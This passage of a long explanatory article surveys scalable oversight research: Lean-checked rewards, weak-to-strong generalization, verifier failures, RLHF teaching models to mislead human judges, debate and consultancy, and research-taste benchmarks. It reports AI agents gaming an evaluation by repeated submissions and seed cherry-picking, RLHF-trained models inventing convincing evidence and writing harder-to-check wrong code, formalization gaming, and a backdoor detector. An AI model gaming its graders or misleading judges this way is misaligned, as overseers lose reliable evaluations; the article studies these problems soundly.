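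The code can also prove the right theorem with a different argument from the paper's. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a prize question about the equations of fluid flow, came with a Lean proof in September. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that this proof does not correspond to the written paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code solves the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the theorem is proved, but the kernel's check does not show that the published argument is right.

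Readers still depend on people or learned graders to check the manuscripts without code. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that the mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. Alex Townsend of Cornell University argued that OpenAI should have released the Lean-verified manuscripts first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

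### Checking the majority answer in Lean

A proof checker can also supply rewards for problems that ask for a number. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses one to correct the main weakness of majority-vote training, which rewards the most common answer even when it is wrong. The policy writes eight answers to a question. A pipeline translates the question and the most common answer into a Lean statement and looks for a proof. If Lean's kernel accepts a proof, every answer that matches the most common one gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0.

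A failed search does not show that the answer is wrong, because the translation or the search may be at fault. Giving every answer zero would be safe but would teach the policy nothing from that question. Chen and colleagues instead use a fallback reward. Let *h* be the majority's share of the eight answers. For an answer outside the majority, let *z* be the share of the other non-majority answers that agree with it, and let *z̄* be the average of *z* over the non-majority answers. With *c* = 0.01, the rewards are

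non-majority answers: h(z − z̄) + ch²

majority answers: −ch + ch²

Suppose four answers are 12, two are 15, one is 9 and one is 20, and the pipeline cannot prove that 12 is right. After division by the standard deviation, each 15 has an advantage of 1.46, the 9 and the 20 each have −1.37, and each 12 has −0.04. The update hardly penalises the majority answer and mainly pushes the policy towards the runner-up, 15, which Lean has not verified either.

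The researchers trained three models, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, on 7,500 competition problems. The table gives their average scores on nine tests of mathematics, programming, instruction following and general knowledge.

| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.0 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
| Majority vote | 32.6 | 30.9 | 41.4 |
| LLM judge | 34.0 | 30.9 | 41.6 |
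| Lean check of the majority answer | 35.4 | 31.9 | 43.9 |
| Answer key | 35.6 | 31.5 | 43.9 |

The Lean check nearly matched the answer key on average, but not on every test. On one set of hard competition problems, the largest model scored 18.3% with the key and 13.8% with the Lean check. On another, it scored 11.3% with the key and 7.5% with the Lean check. A higher score on general knowledge with the Lean check made up for most of the difference in the average.

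Small gaps between the methods may also be noise. Chen and colleagues tried a version that rewarded the majority answer whenever the Lean check failed. As they define the rewards, this is the same as plain majority voting, since the majority answer earns 1 whether the check passes or fails. But it averaged 4.4 points lower than plain voting for the smaller Qwen model and 7.3 points lower for the larger one. Unless the two versions differed in some other way, results vary considerably from run to run.

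Only 84.5% of the answers the pipeline accepted on the training problems were right, though this was better than the 75.9% for an LLM judge. The pipeline also accepted 88.0% of the right answers, compared with the judge's 96.1%. Chen and colleagues attribute its errors to the steps before the kernel, such as translation. Training probably worked despite these errors because the policy supplied only a short answer and had little influence over how the pipeline translated the question. A policy that also wrote the formal statement could learn to choose statements that are easy to prove, which *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) calls formalization gaming.

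## Training a stronger model on a weaker model's labels

Proof checkers cover only formalised problems. On most other tasks the labels come from people or from models, and a model in training may become better at the task than its supervisors. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this situation by analogy at OpenAI. A small language model stood in for the human supervisor, and a large one stood in for a future model that outperforms people. Their procedure had three steps:

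1. They fine-tuned the small model on correct labels for half of the data, and it then labelled the other half.
2. They fine-tuned the large model, called the student, on those labels, including the wrong ones.
3. They fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score is the ceiling.

The performance gap recovered is the share of the distance between the supervisor and the ceiling that the student covers:

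PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60, the student 75 and the ceiling is 80, the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the student scores the same as its supervisor, and a negative PGR means it scores lower. The measure becomes unstable when the supervisor's score is close to the ceiling. With a supervisor at 78 and a ceiling of 80, one point of noise in the student's score changes the PGR by 0.5.

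### Results on language, chess and reward modelling

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. They tried three kinds of task:

| Task | What the model predicts | Gap recovered by plain training | What raised it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 language data sets | Which of two labels is right, for example whether an answer is correct | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | An added confidence term |
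| Chess puzzles | The best move | Close to zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when the models were close in size | Intermediate models |
| Reward modelling | Which of two chatbot answers people preferred | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% | Extra training on the text of the conversations |

Students outperformed their supervisors in nearly every setting, but they recovered the least of the performance gap in reward modelling, the only one of the three tasks that produces a grader for other models. If the supervisor scores 60 and the ceiling is 80, a student that recovers 10% of the gap scores only 62. The researchers measured accuracy only on fixed comparisons and did not train a policy against any of these reward models, so the results do not show how easily a policy could exploit one.

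In chess, the performance gap recovered (PGR) fell as the student grew. Some students with much weaker supervisors did worse than the same model without any fine-tuning. The PGR does not measure this because it compares the student only with the supervisor and the ceiling. Passing the labels up through two intermediate models improved the results in chess, but helped little on the language tasks and not at all in reward modelling.

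The confidence term made the largest difference on the language tasks. It replaces the supervisor's label with a mixture:

target = (1 − α) · supervisor's probability + α · student's own answer

The student's own prediction counts as 1 for "true" or 0 for "false". If the supervisor gives a statement a 20% chance of being true, the student predicts "true", and α is 0.75 (the value for the largest students), the target is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.8, so training pushes the student towards its own answer. The threshold for "true" moves so that half of each batch lies above it, which keeps the student from giving every example the same label. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this method raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%.

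The term reinforces the student's answers whether or not they are right, so it helps only when the student is more reliable than the supervisor where they disagree. When the two models were close in size, it sometimes made results worse.

### Why a student can outperform its supervisor

A student model trained on large amounts of text may already represent the difference between true and false statements, in which case the labels only need to train it to report that difference. The supervisor's mistakes may follow no pattern that the student can easily represent, so after a short training run the student reports the difference and avoids copying many of the mistakes.

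Burns and colleagues found evidence for both parts of this explanation. Larger students agreed with their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to copy them. Fine-tuning on the weak labels, some of which were wrong, also made the correct label easier to extract from a student's internal activations. A linear classifier trained on correct labels was 72% accurate using the original model's activations and 78% accurate using those of the fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82%.

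Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved how large the improvement must be in a simplified setting. They define the misfit as the student's average squared difference from the weak labels after training on them. Then

student's true error ≤ supervisor's true error − misfit

The theorem makes four assumptions:

- The task is to predict a number, and squared error measures the loss.
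- The functions that the student can learn form a convex set, which means that any weighted average of two of them also belongs to the set. This holds when developers train only the last linear layer of a network.
- The true function is in that set.
- Training finds the function in the set that fits the weak labels best over the whole distribution of inputs.

A student that can only learn a single constant is trained on four inputs whose true value is always 10. The supervisor labels them 13, 9, 12 and 10, with an average squared error of 3.5. The constant that best fits these labels is their mean, 11. The student's misfit, its average squared difference from the labels, is 2.5. Its squared error against the true value is 1, which is the supervisor's error minus the misfit (3.5 − 2.5). Averaging removes the scatter in the supervisor's errors but leaves their average bias of +1.

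In the proof, training finds the point in the student's set nearest to the weak labels. Because the set is convex and contains the truth, the lines from that point to the labels and to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from the labels to the truth is at least the sum of the squared lengths of those two lines.

Charikar and colleagues also proved a version for finite data and a student that can only approximate the truth, at the cost of extra error terms. These terms can matter. In an experiment on predicting a property of molecules, they trained one student on each of eight supervisors' labels, and every student's true error was larger than its supervisor's error minus the misfit. That difference still helped in choosing among the students, because the one with the smallest difference also had the lowest true error. Calculating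 it requires some correct labels to measure the supervisor's error. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the result to classification, with KL divergence as the misfit. The proof shows a reduction in cross-entropy loss, which does not always mean more correct answers.

### When the student copies the mistakes

The example with four inputs also shows how the method fails. If the supervisor labels every input 11, the student learns 11, so the misfit and the gain are both zero. They are also zero if the student is flexible enough to memorise the labels 13, 9, 12 and 10. A student improves on its supervisor only to the extent that its answers differ from the labels, and those differences have to come from the supervisor's errors.

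A large misfit therefore does not prove a gain. Suppose the true values are 8, 9, 11 and 12 and the supervisor labels them all correctly. A student limited to a constant learns 10. Its misfit is 2.5, as before, but its error is now 2.5 higher than the supervisor's. Charikar and colleagues found that the misfit matched the loss in accuracy when they swapped the roles of their weak and strong networks. The student also did worse than its supervisor without a swap when they had little pretraining data, because the larger network had learned a poorer representation than the smaller one.

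Burns and colleagues tested how the pattern of a supervisor's errors affects a student's tendency to copy them. They froze a language model's representation of science questions and trained a supervisor on only some of its features. The student used all the features, so it could reproduce the supervisor exactly, and it ended up hardly more accurate than the supervisor. When they instead flipped correct labels at random until the labels were as inaccurate as the supervisor's, the student became much more accurate than the labels. In another test, they put the errors on the longest prompts, an easy pattern to learn, and the student overfitted to them much faster than to a weak model's natural errors.

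In the most extreme test, each question included the supervisor's label, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The student could match the labels just by repeating them. The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with plain training, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence term.

Burns and colleagues warn that copying the supervisor's mistakes may be a smaller problem in their experiments than it would be with human supervisors. A future model that has learned from enormous amounts of human writing will probably be good at predicting what a person would say, including the person's mistakes, while GPT-4 had no comparable practice at predicting the mistakes of a small language model. They also warn that people may make different kinds of errors from small models.

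Their other main caveat is that pretraining data contain human-level work on many of the tested subjects, which may make the student's ability unusually easy to bring out, whereas superhuman knowledge might not appear in any text. They partly addressed this with an image experiment in which the student had learned from pictures without labels. The student was supervised by an older network with 56.6% accuracy and reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, a PGR of about 0.42. So the effect does not require earlier exposure to labelled examples, although people are still good at recognising everyday objects.

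Errors that both models share cause trouble for the same reason as regular errors. If the supervisor and the student have learned the same misconception, the wrong labels fit the student's representation and training reinforces them. Shared mistakes therefore limit what a student can correct, just as they weaken a panel of judges.

### Long training and unfamiliar data

With unlimited data and training, a sufficiently flexible student would imitate its supervisor perfectly, errors included. Burns and colleagues found signs of this well before the student had finished one pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping each run at its best point would have raised the performance gap recovered (PGR) by 15 percentage points over its value at the end of training. Finding that point required correct labels, which a developer would not have in the situation they were simulating.

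*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses a small case in which both stages are visible. The artificial data resemble pictures with two kinds of clue, one easy to learn, such as a dog's face, and one harder, such as its tail. The supervisor is a linear network that cannot use the harder clue, so it guesses on pictures that show only a tail. The student is a nonlinear network that can use both.

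Suppose 20% of the pictures show only the hard clue. The supervisor mislabels half of these, so 10% of all the labels are wrong. Many other pictures contain both clues, and the supervisor labels them correctly from the easy one. The student can learn from these pictures what the hard clue means, then correct the supervisor's mistakes on pictures that show only that clue. Oh and colleagues proved that, with abundant data, the student reaches almost zero error on new pictures while its answers still differ from a substantial share of its training labels. When they continued training until the student matched every label, its error on new pictures rose almost to the supervisor's level. With scarce data, the student memorises its training pictures anyway, and whether it still does well on new ones depends on how many training pictures it has.

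In all these experiments, the supervisor labeled the kind of data it had learned from. A human expert may have to judge unfamiliar data, such as a radiologist reading scans from an unfamiliar machine. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained a supervisor on ordinary photographs and had it label photographs corrupted in 19 different ways. On 11 of the 19 kinds of corruption, the student did worse than its supervisor.

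Jeon and colleagues' remedy, RAVEN, uses several supervisors and learns how much weight to give each one while it trains the student. At first the student sees only examples on which all the supervisors agree. Without this stage, it could favour the supervisor whose labels most resemble its own untrained guesses. RAVEN usually gave the most weight to the most accurate supervisor, though it had no correct labels. Jeon and colleagues report improvements of 33% to 57% over the best alternative method on shifted data. The supervisors in the basic version differ only in their random starting points, which gives some variety, but no weighting can remove a mistake that all of them make.

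### Choosing supervisors by what the student inherits

Giving the most weight to the most accurate supervisor is not always right either. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, split a supervisor's error into a part that the student can represent, and therefore inherits, and a part that it filters out. For a student that finds the best linear fit to the labels,

student's error = error it would have with perfect labels + inherited part

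In one example, two supervisors have the same error of 5, but one produces a student with an error of 3 and the other a student with an error of 6. This happens if the student's error with perfect labels is 2 and the supervisor's error has two parts, 4 and 1. If the student filters out the larger part, its error is 2 + 1 = 3, but if it filters out the smaller part, its error is 2 + 4 = 6, which is worse than the supervisor's. Weighting supervisors by accuracy can therefore give almost no weight to one whose large errors would not have harmed the student.

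A developer cannot make this choice from unlabelled data alone, however much there is. Li and Cai construct two situations in which the inputs, the supervisors' labels and the trained students are identical, and only the unknown true answers differ. Training on the first supervisor's labels gives a student whose error is 1 higher than the supervisor's in one situation and 3 lower in the other, although the misfit is 1 in both. The misfit theorem, which would guarantee a gain of at least 1, does not apply because the student cannot represent the truth.

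A few correct labels can resolve the remaining differences between the candidate students. The number of labels needed depends mainly on the number of these differences, which is at most one fewer than the number of supervisors, and not on the size of the student's representation. These results cover students that are linear in the labels, such as a linear layer on top of a frozen network, but not the fine-tuning of a whole language model.

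### Critiques and policy changes in place of labels

A supervisor that cannot solve a problem may still notice a missing condition in someone else's solution. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the weak model's comments instead of its labels. The strong model answers, the weak model criticises the answer, and the strong model revises it. With a 3.8-billion-parameter critic, a 14-billion-parameter model improved from 61.6% to 72.1% on an instruction-following test, and from 50.5% to 52.0% on GPQA-Diamond. On 60 competition problems, a critic that could solve only 40% by itself raised a stronger model's score from 71.7% to 75.0%, a difference of two problems.

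Some of this gain probably comes from the second attempt rather than the critique. The experiment did not include a version in which the strong model revised without a critique. But the researchers also tested critiques that had turned a correct answer into a wrong one, where they could find them, and the model still scored 68.3% on the instruction-following test. On GPQA-Diamond, such critiques removed the benefit. With 16 attempts per question, the model found a right answer to 83.3% of the questions with these critiques, compared with 83.8% without revision and 90.4% with each answer's own critique.

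Jin and colleagues also trained the strong model to answer as it would after a good critique. They kept a critique for training only if it was relevant and the revised answer was correct. Because this filter checks correctness, the method still needs an answer key in addition to the critic's guidance.

Another option is to pass on what training changed in the weak model. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, started with a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher that reinforcement learning had raised from 28.5% to 51.3% on a 2024 maths competition. A 7-billion-parameter student already scored 56.7%, and training it to imitate the teacher lowered its score to about 50%. Feng and colleagues instead rewarded the student according to

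shift = log p(answer | teacher after training) − log p(answer | teacher before training)

If training doubled the probability of a word, that word contributes +0.69, however likely the teacher was to use it before training. The subtraction removes the teacher's original word probabilities and keeps the effect of the reward. In theory, it recovers the reward. As in majority-vote training, the best policy under a KL penalty of strength *β* reweights each answer by e^(reward/*β*), so the shift equals reward/*β* minus a constant for each prompt. This is exact only if the teacher's training reached that optimum.

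With this signal, the student rose to 63.1%, and a 4-billion-parameter student rose from 72.5% to 77.6%. Both were better than the teacher from the start. But the teacher had learned from verifiable rewards, so the signal still came originally from an exact check. Feng and colleagues also found that the shift tracks accuracy only under certain conditions on answer length and KL divergence.

### AI agents searching for better methods

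In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the task of finding ways to train a 4-billion-parameter model on preference labels from a half-billion-parameter model. Each agent ran its own experiments and shared its findings on a forum. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

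The agents never saw the test labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and received a PGR each time. They exploited this, for example by trying many random seeds and keeping the ones that scored best. They also found shortcuts unrelated to weak supervision. On maths problems, they noticed that the most frequent answer was often right. On programming tasks, they worked out which solutions came from the same model and which models were usually correct. The researchers therefore ran the main search on chat preferences, because they had found that data harder to exploit, and reserved maths and programming for testing whether ideas carried over.

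The highest-scoring method worked on both new subjects. A second method worked on maths but failed on programming, because it relied on the strong model's untrained judgements, which were much worse there. The researchers allowed new settings for each subject but no changes to the methods.

Wen and colleagues also tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. This method had reached a PGR of 0.78 in the original search. It estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong, combines the label with the strong model's own preference, trains on the result and repeats. On the production data it gained half a point, which is within the noise. The model's initial preferences between the two answers were too slight to correct many labels. The researchers suspect they measured these preferences badly, because they asked for a one-letter choice without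 letting the model reason first.

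## Judging work the grader could not have produced

The students in the previous section could correct some of a weak supervisor's labelling mistakes. When a weak grader supplies the reward in reinforcement learning, developers usually rely on another assumption, that checking an answer is easier than producing it. This is clearly true for some problems, such as factoring. Anyone with a calculator can confirm that 83 × 97 is 8,051, while finding the two factors takes longer. That check works because the grader can multiply the factors. But if a model reports only that there are 1,260 ways to seat some guests, a grader without the answer key may have to solve the problem to check the answer.

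Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, tested how well language models check each other's work. Fourteen open models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-4o each answered about 4,400 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Each model then judged answers from all 15, seeing the question and the solution but no reference answer. It reasoned in writing before giving a verdict, which the researchers compared with the known answer.

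### Stronger models make less visible mistakes

The drop in a verifier's catch rate mentioned in the first section comes from this work. The verifier, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, caught 68% of the wrong maths answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 17% of those from the newer Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so the drop is not just due to strong models failing on harder problems.

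They attribute it to the kind of mistake the models make. Weak models often contradicted themselves or made obvious slips. A strong model that missed a case early on tended to reason consistently from there, and its solution looked sound. A separate LLM judge that searched the solutions for surface errors found fewer in those written by stronger models.

The effect on accepted answers can be large. The table illustrates this for 1,000 answers in each case, using the two measured rejection rates, invented accuracies of 40% and 80%, and an assumed 90% acceptance rate for right answers.

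| | Solver right 40% of the time | Solver right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 600 | 200 |
| Share of wrong answers rejected | 68% | 17% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 192 | 166 |
| Right answers accepted | 360 | 720 |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 35% | 19% |

The stronger solver makes a third as many mistakes as the weaker one, but almost as many of its mistakes get past the verifier. Checking lowers the weaker solver's error rate from 60% to 35%, but the stronger solver's only from 20% to 19%. If the same verifier supplied the training reward, right answers would earn more than wrong ones by an average of 0.58 with the weaker solver and 0.07 with the stronger. This difference is the quantity *J* of the earlier sections.

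### Right answers to hard problems

Verifiers accepted nearly all right answers to easy problems but far fewer to hard ones, while their rejection of wrong answers showed no clear trend with difficulty. Gupta and Joshi report that one verifier rejected 0.6% of the right answers in the easiest quarter of the problems and 49.0% in the hardest quarter.

Zhou and colleagues found a likely cause in the verifiers' written reasoning. A verifier tended to solve the problem itself and compare its solution with the one it was judging. On hard problems its own solution was often wrong, so it rejected right answers that disagreed with it. In the hard set, the verifier's reasoning contained such a mistake for 39.1% of the wrongly rejected answers. In these cases the verifier had no advantage over the model it was judging, because it was relying on its own ability to solve the problem. Losing reward for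 these answers is especially unfortunate for training, because right answers to hard problems are rare and the policy has the most to learn from them.

Using a stronger verifier had limited benefit. The researchers scored each verifier by averaging the share of right answers it accepted and the share of wrong answers it rejected, so guessing would score 50%. On problems of medium difficulty, this score rose steadily with the verifier's own problem-solving ability, but on hard maths problems it levelled off at about 65%. When the solver was strong or the problems were very hard, GPT-4o improved the final accuracy hardly more than a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, and neither added more than about 10 percentage points.

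Checking worked best on the output of weak and medium solvers. On 181 fairly easy maths problems, filtering with GPT-4o narrowed the gap between a 9-billion- and a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model from 10.3 points to 2.5. That is useful for saving computation, but supervising a model stronger than the grader is the opposite case. The models are old, but the effect of solver strength also appeared with reasoning models and with a 235-billion-parameter verifier.

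### Human approval as the reward

People have the same difficulty, and training can make it worse. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a policy against a stand-in for people's approval. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models, each on a different task with known answers.

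In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. One reward model was trained on people's verdicts on such arguments, and another on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots. In the programming task, the model wrote solutions to problems with an average of 34 tests each. A pilot study had shown that people judge a program by writing two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. This reward matched human verdicts almost as well as different people's verdicts matched each other.

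They then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge answers from before and after training, without telling them which were which. The readers had three minutes per question. The students had ten minutes per program and could run it on tests of their own.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
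|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of answers that were actually correct hardly changed. To keep the comparison fair, the last two columns cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training. Between 71% and 90% of the judges, depending on the setup, made more mistakes on the trained model's answers, so a few gullible judges do not explain the result either.

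The policy trained only against the automatic reward, without these judges, but what it learned also misled people because the reward had reproduced some of their weaknesses. In the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence, such as statistics, and stopped contradicting itself. Its wrong programs were harder to read, so the students had to rely on tests, and the programs often passed every test the students wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the official tests. The untrained model's wrong program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but it usually would have been easier to reject because its error was in a clearly separate function.

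The time limits affect how widely the result applies. Few people can read 5,000 tokens closely in three minutes, and the correct answers came from groups of readers who had no time limit. The judges were not careless, since the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained model's. But the experiment does not show that the same people would have been fooled if they had an hour for each question. The result applies most directly to the quick ratings that developers collect in bulk.

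### Judging research proposals

A patient expert can establish the answer to a reading question or a programming problem, but the outcome of a research proposal may be unknown for years. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) therefore measures how well models predict experienced researchers' preferences between proposals for AI safety research.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. At first the researchers agreed on 53% of comparisons, about what chance would give. When a researcher was still strongly confident in a judgement after the discussion, other researchers agreed with it 68% of the time. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points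 above the other, and they estimate that other researchers would agree with those judgements 77% of the time.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels on 60% of the pairs. All the other models scored within the range that chance could produce, some as low as 41%. Fable 5 scored 48% when it reasoned briefly and 60% when it reasoned at length, but most of the other models did not improve with longer reasoning. Some of the errors had little to do with research. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its original question, which the instructions had told them not to do.

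With only 92 pairs, 60% is just about distinguishable from guessing. The human figure is also an estimate of how often researchers agree, which is lower than how often they are right. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better and two researchers each pick it 87% of the time, with independent errors. They will agree on 77% of the pairs (0.87² + 0.13²), and even a perfect judge would match one researcher's labels only 87% of the time. The human judges also had a clear advantage because they, unlike the models, could discuss and revise their scores.

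Newer models have not closed the gap. In the newsletter *AI #195* (November 2026), Zvi reports that scores on TASTE fall over time once a shortcut is removed, and that some models, especially OpenAI's, score below chance. Random guessing would score 50%, so a score reliably below that would mean that the model's preferences are consistent and opposed to the researchers'. Zvi suggests that this may reflect a difference in research philosophy, on questions where the supposed right answer is a matter of opinion.

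The researchers' own discussions give some support to that reading. Baig and colleagues traced 23% of the disagreements to different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would generalise, 21% to different views of what makes a proposal valuable, and only 17% to misreading. Still, a developer who used such a model as a reward would train the policy to write proposals that experienced researchers like less, and the benchmark cannot show which side is right.

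### Debate and consultancy

If a judge cannot find the flaw in a strong model's answer, another strong model might point it out. In a debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. The argument for debate is that recognising a flaw takes less skill than finding it. If one step in a 40-step argument is wrong, a judge who could not check them all can still check the one the opponent attacks. A debater who invents a quotation also risks being exposed by an opponent who has read the same passage. For debate to work, true arguments must be systematically more persuasive to the judge than false ones, and whether they are is an empirical question.

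Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to believe it. Khan and colleagues tested both with models of different strengths in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), and found that more persuasive models made debate more accurate. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues recount in *Confirmation bias* (2025) that judges in the consultancy tests agreed with stronger consultants more often, and so became less accurate. This is encouraging for debate, because persuasiveness does less harm when an equally skilled opponent can answer.

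But the comparison depends on how the consultant gets its answer. Researchers usually assign it the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise, so a judge who always believes it scores 50%. A model in actual use argues for the answer it would have given anyway. If that answer is right 75% of the time, a judge who always believes the model scores 75%. A debate that brings judges to 70% would then beat the consultant with assigned answers but lose to the one that chooses its own. Kenton and colleagues (2024) included this second version, called open consultancy, in a broad comparison with weak language models as judges. Recchia and colleagues report that open consultancy was difficult to beat reliably in both that comparison and their own.

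Some of debate's benefit may come from judges reading a case for each side, even without rebuttals. The strongest baseline that Arnesen and colleagues (2024) compared with debate gave judges separate arguments for both answers.

Prover-verifier training, which Kirchner and colleagues (2024) applied to problems with checkable answers, trains the producer to write solutions that a weaker verifier can check. The policy earns reward for solutions that are correct and that the verifier accepts, which encourages clear steps. The verifier is trained on misleading solutions written to fool it. This directly addresses the failure in RLHF where a convincing wrong answer earns as much reward as a convincing right one. But training requires knowing which solutions are correct, so for research proposals or medical advice the method would have to rely on clear writing carrying over from problems with known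 answers.

### Judges who already believe the answer

Recchia and colleagues tested simpler kinds of help for judging a model known to be right most of the time, which is the situation a human overseer will probably face. Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports one's existing beliefs, is a particular danger here because the judge starts out expecting the model to be right.

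In the first of two experiments, 192 non-experts answered difficult two-option questions on which GPT-4 was 75% accurate. They gave a probability for each answer before and after talking with the model. Half first read GPT-4's arguments for both options. Reading these arguments made people more accurate where the model was wrong, but not overall.

Simple arithmetic shows how both can be true. Let *a* be the model's accuracy, *c* the share of its wrong answers that a judge overturns, and *e* the share of its right answers that the judge overturns. With two options,

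judge's accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)c

If 75% of the answers are right (*a* = 75%), a judge who overturns 40% of the wrong answers and 15% of the right ones is 73.75% accurate, slightly worse than a judge who accepts everything. Accepting everything is hard to beat on accuracy, but a grader that does so is useless because it never rejects a mistake.

In the second experiment, people read long answers by GPT-4 and could check them online. One group also received guidance from GPT-4 on how to research its claims. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after doing research, even when the answers were wrong, and the guidance gave no overall advantage. So access to outside sources isn't enough if people use them mainly to confirm what they have read.

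An influential 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues gave a more hopeful result: people talking with a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that on factual questions, people who continued the conversation beyond one exchange were *less* likely to be right. Some of the original gain could have come from people giving their own answer where they knew it and otherwise accepting the model's. This strategy combines two sources of knowledge without anyone detecting the model's errors, and it gives no gain over the model alone once the model knows everything the person knows.

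### When checking stops being easier

These results suggest that a weaker grader is likely to fail under four conditions. One is a lack of independent evidence. The people in the 2022 experiment had some, because they had facts that the model lacked. Experiments can also provide it, as *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) shows for a different part of research judgement. A model designs experiments for a fixed problem, a separate coding agent runs them, and the model interprets the results. On eight such tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half the experimental computation of the best human experts to reach the same score, though the interval for this advantage runs from 1.15 to 4.37 times. Designing experiments and comparing written proposals are different skills, so the contrast with TASTE is only suggestive. But a bad experiment still produces a poor result, however well the model argues for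 it. Anthropic similarly says it confined a group of automated alignment researchers to problems with an objective benchmark because flawed human judgement could miss their errors on tasks that are hard to supervise.

Errors can also be too subtle for the grader to notice. Strong maths models, for example, can produce solutions that are coherent but wrong. Tools for finding such errors are hard to test, because researchers often have to plant the errors themselves. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that uses a model's internal activations. It was nearly perfect on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs under a certain trigger, but barely better than guessing on programs from the model that Wen and colleagues had trained with RLHF.

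A third condition is that the producer is rewarded for persuading. As a control, Wen and colleagues trained on exact correctness instead of the stand-in for approval. The model became more accurate, and its wrong answers misled people far less often, so the imperfect reward caused most of the damage, rather than reinforcement learning itself. Many tests of consultancy and debate prompt a model to argue but don't train it to win, so they may overestimate how well judges would do against a model that had been through a long training run.

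The remaining condition is a widening gap between producer and grader. Engels and colleagues (2025) estimated how the success of oversight falls as this gap grows. Chess ratings illustrate how steep such a fall can be. A player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect 9% of the points, and one rated 800 below only 1%. If debate, for example, added a fixed 400 points to a judge's rating, the judge would be even with a producer rated 400 points higher but could still expect only 9% against one rated 800 points higher.

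On two-option questions, the stronger the model, the fewer right answers a judge can overturn and still do better than accepting every answer. The judge does better only if *e*, the share of right answers it overturns, is less than *c*(1 − *a*)/*a*, where *c* is the share of wrong answers it catches and *a* is the model's accuracy. For a judge that catches 40% of wrong answers, that limit is 13% when the model is 75% accurate, 2.1% at 95%, and 0.4% at 99%. These figures assume that the judge still catches 40% as the model improves, although the maths verifiers caught a smaller share of mistakes as the solver improved.

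## What training on a grader leaves in the model: GPT-4o and o3

When a grader rewards a behavior by mistake, training can teach the model to repeat that behavior, even after release in conversations that nobody scores. This happened in April 2025 to ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week.

### User ratings and the April 2025 update to GPT-4o

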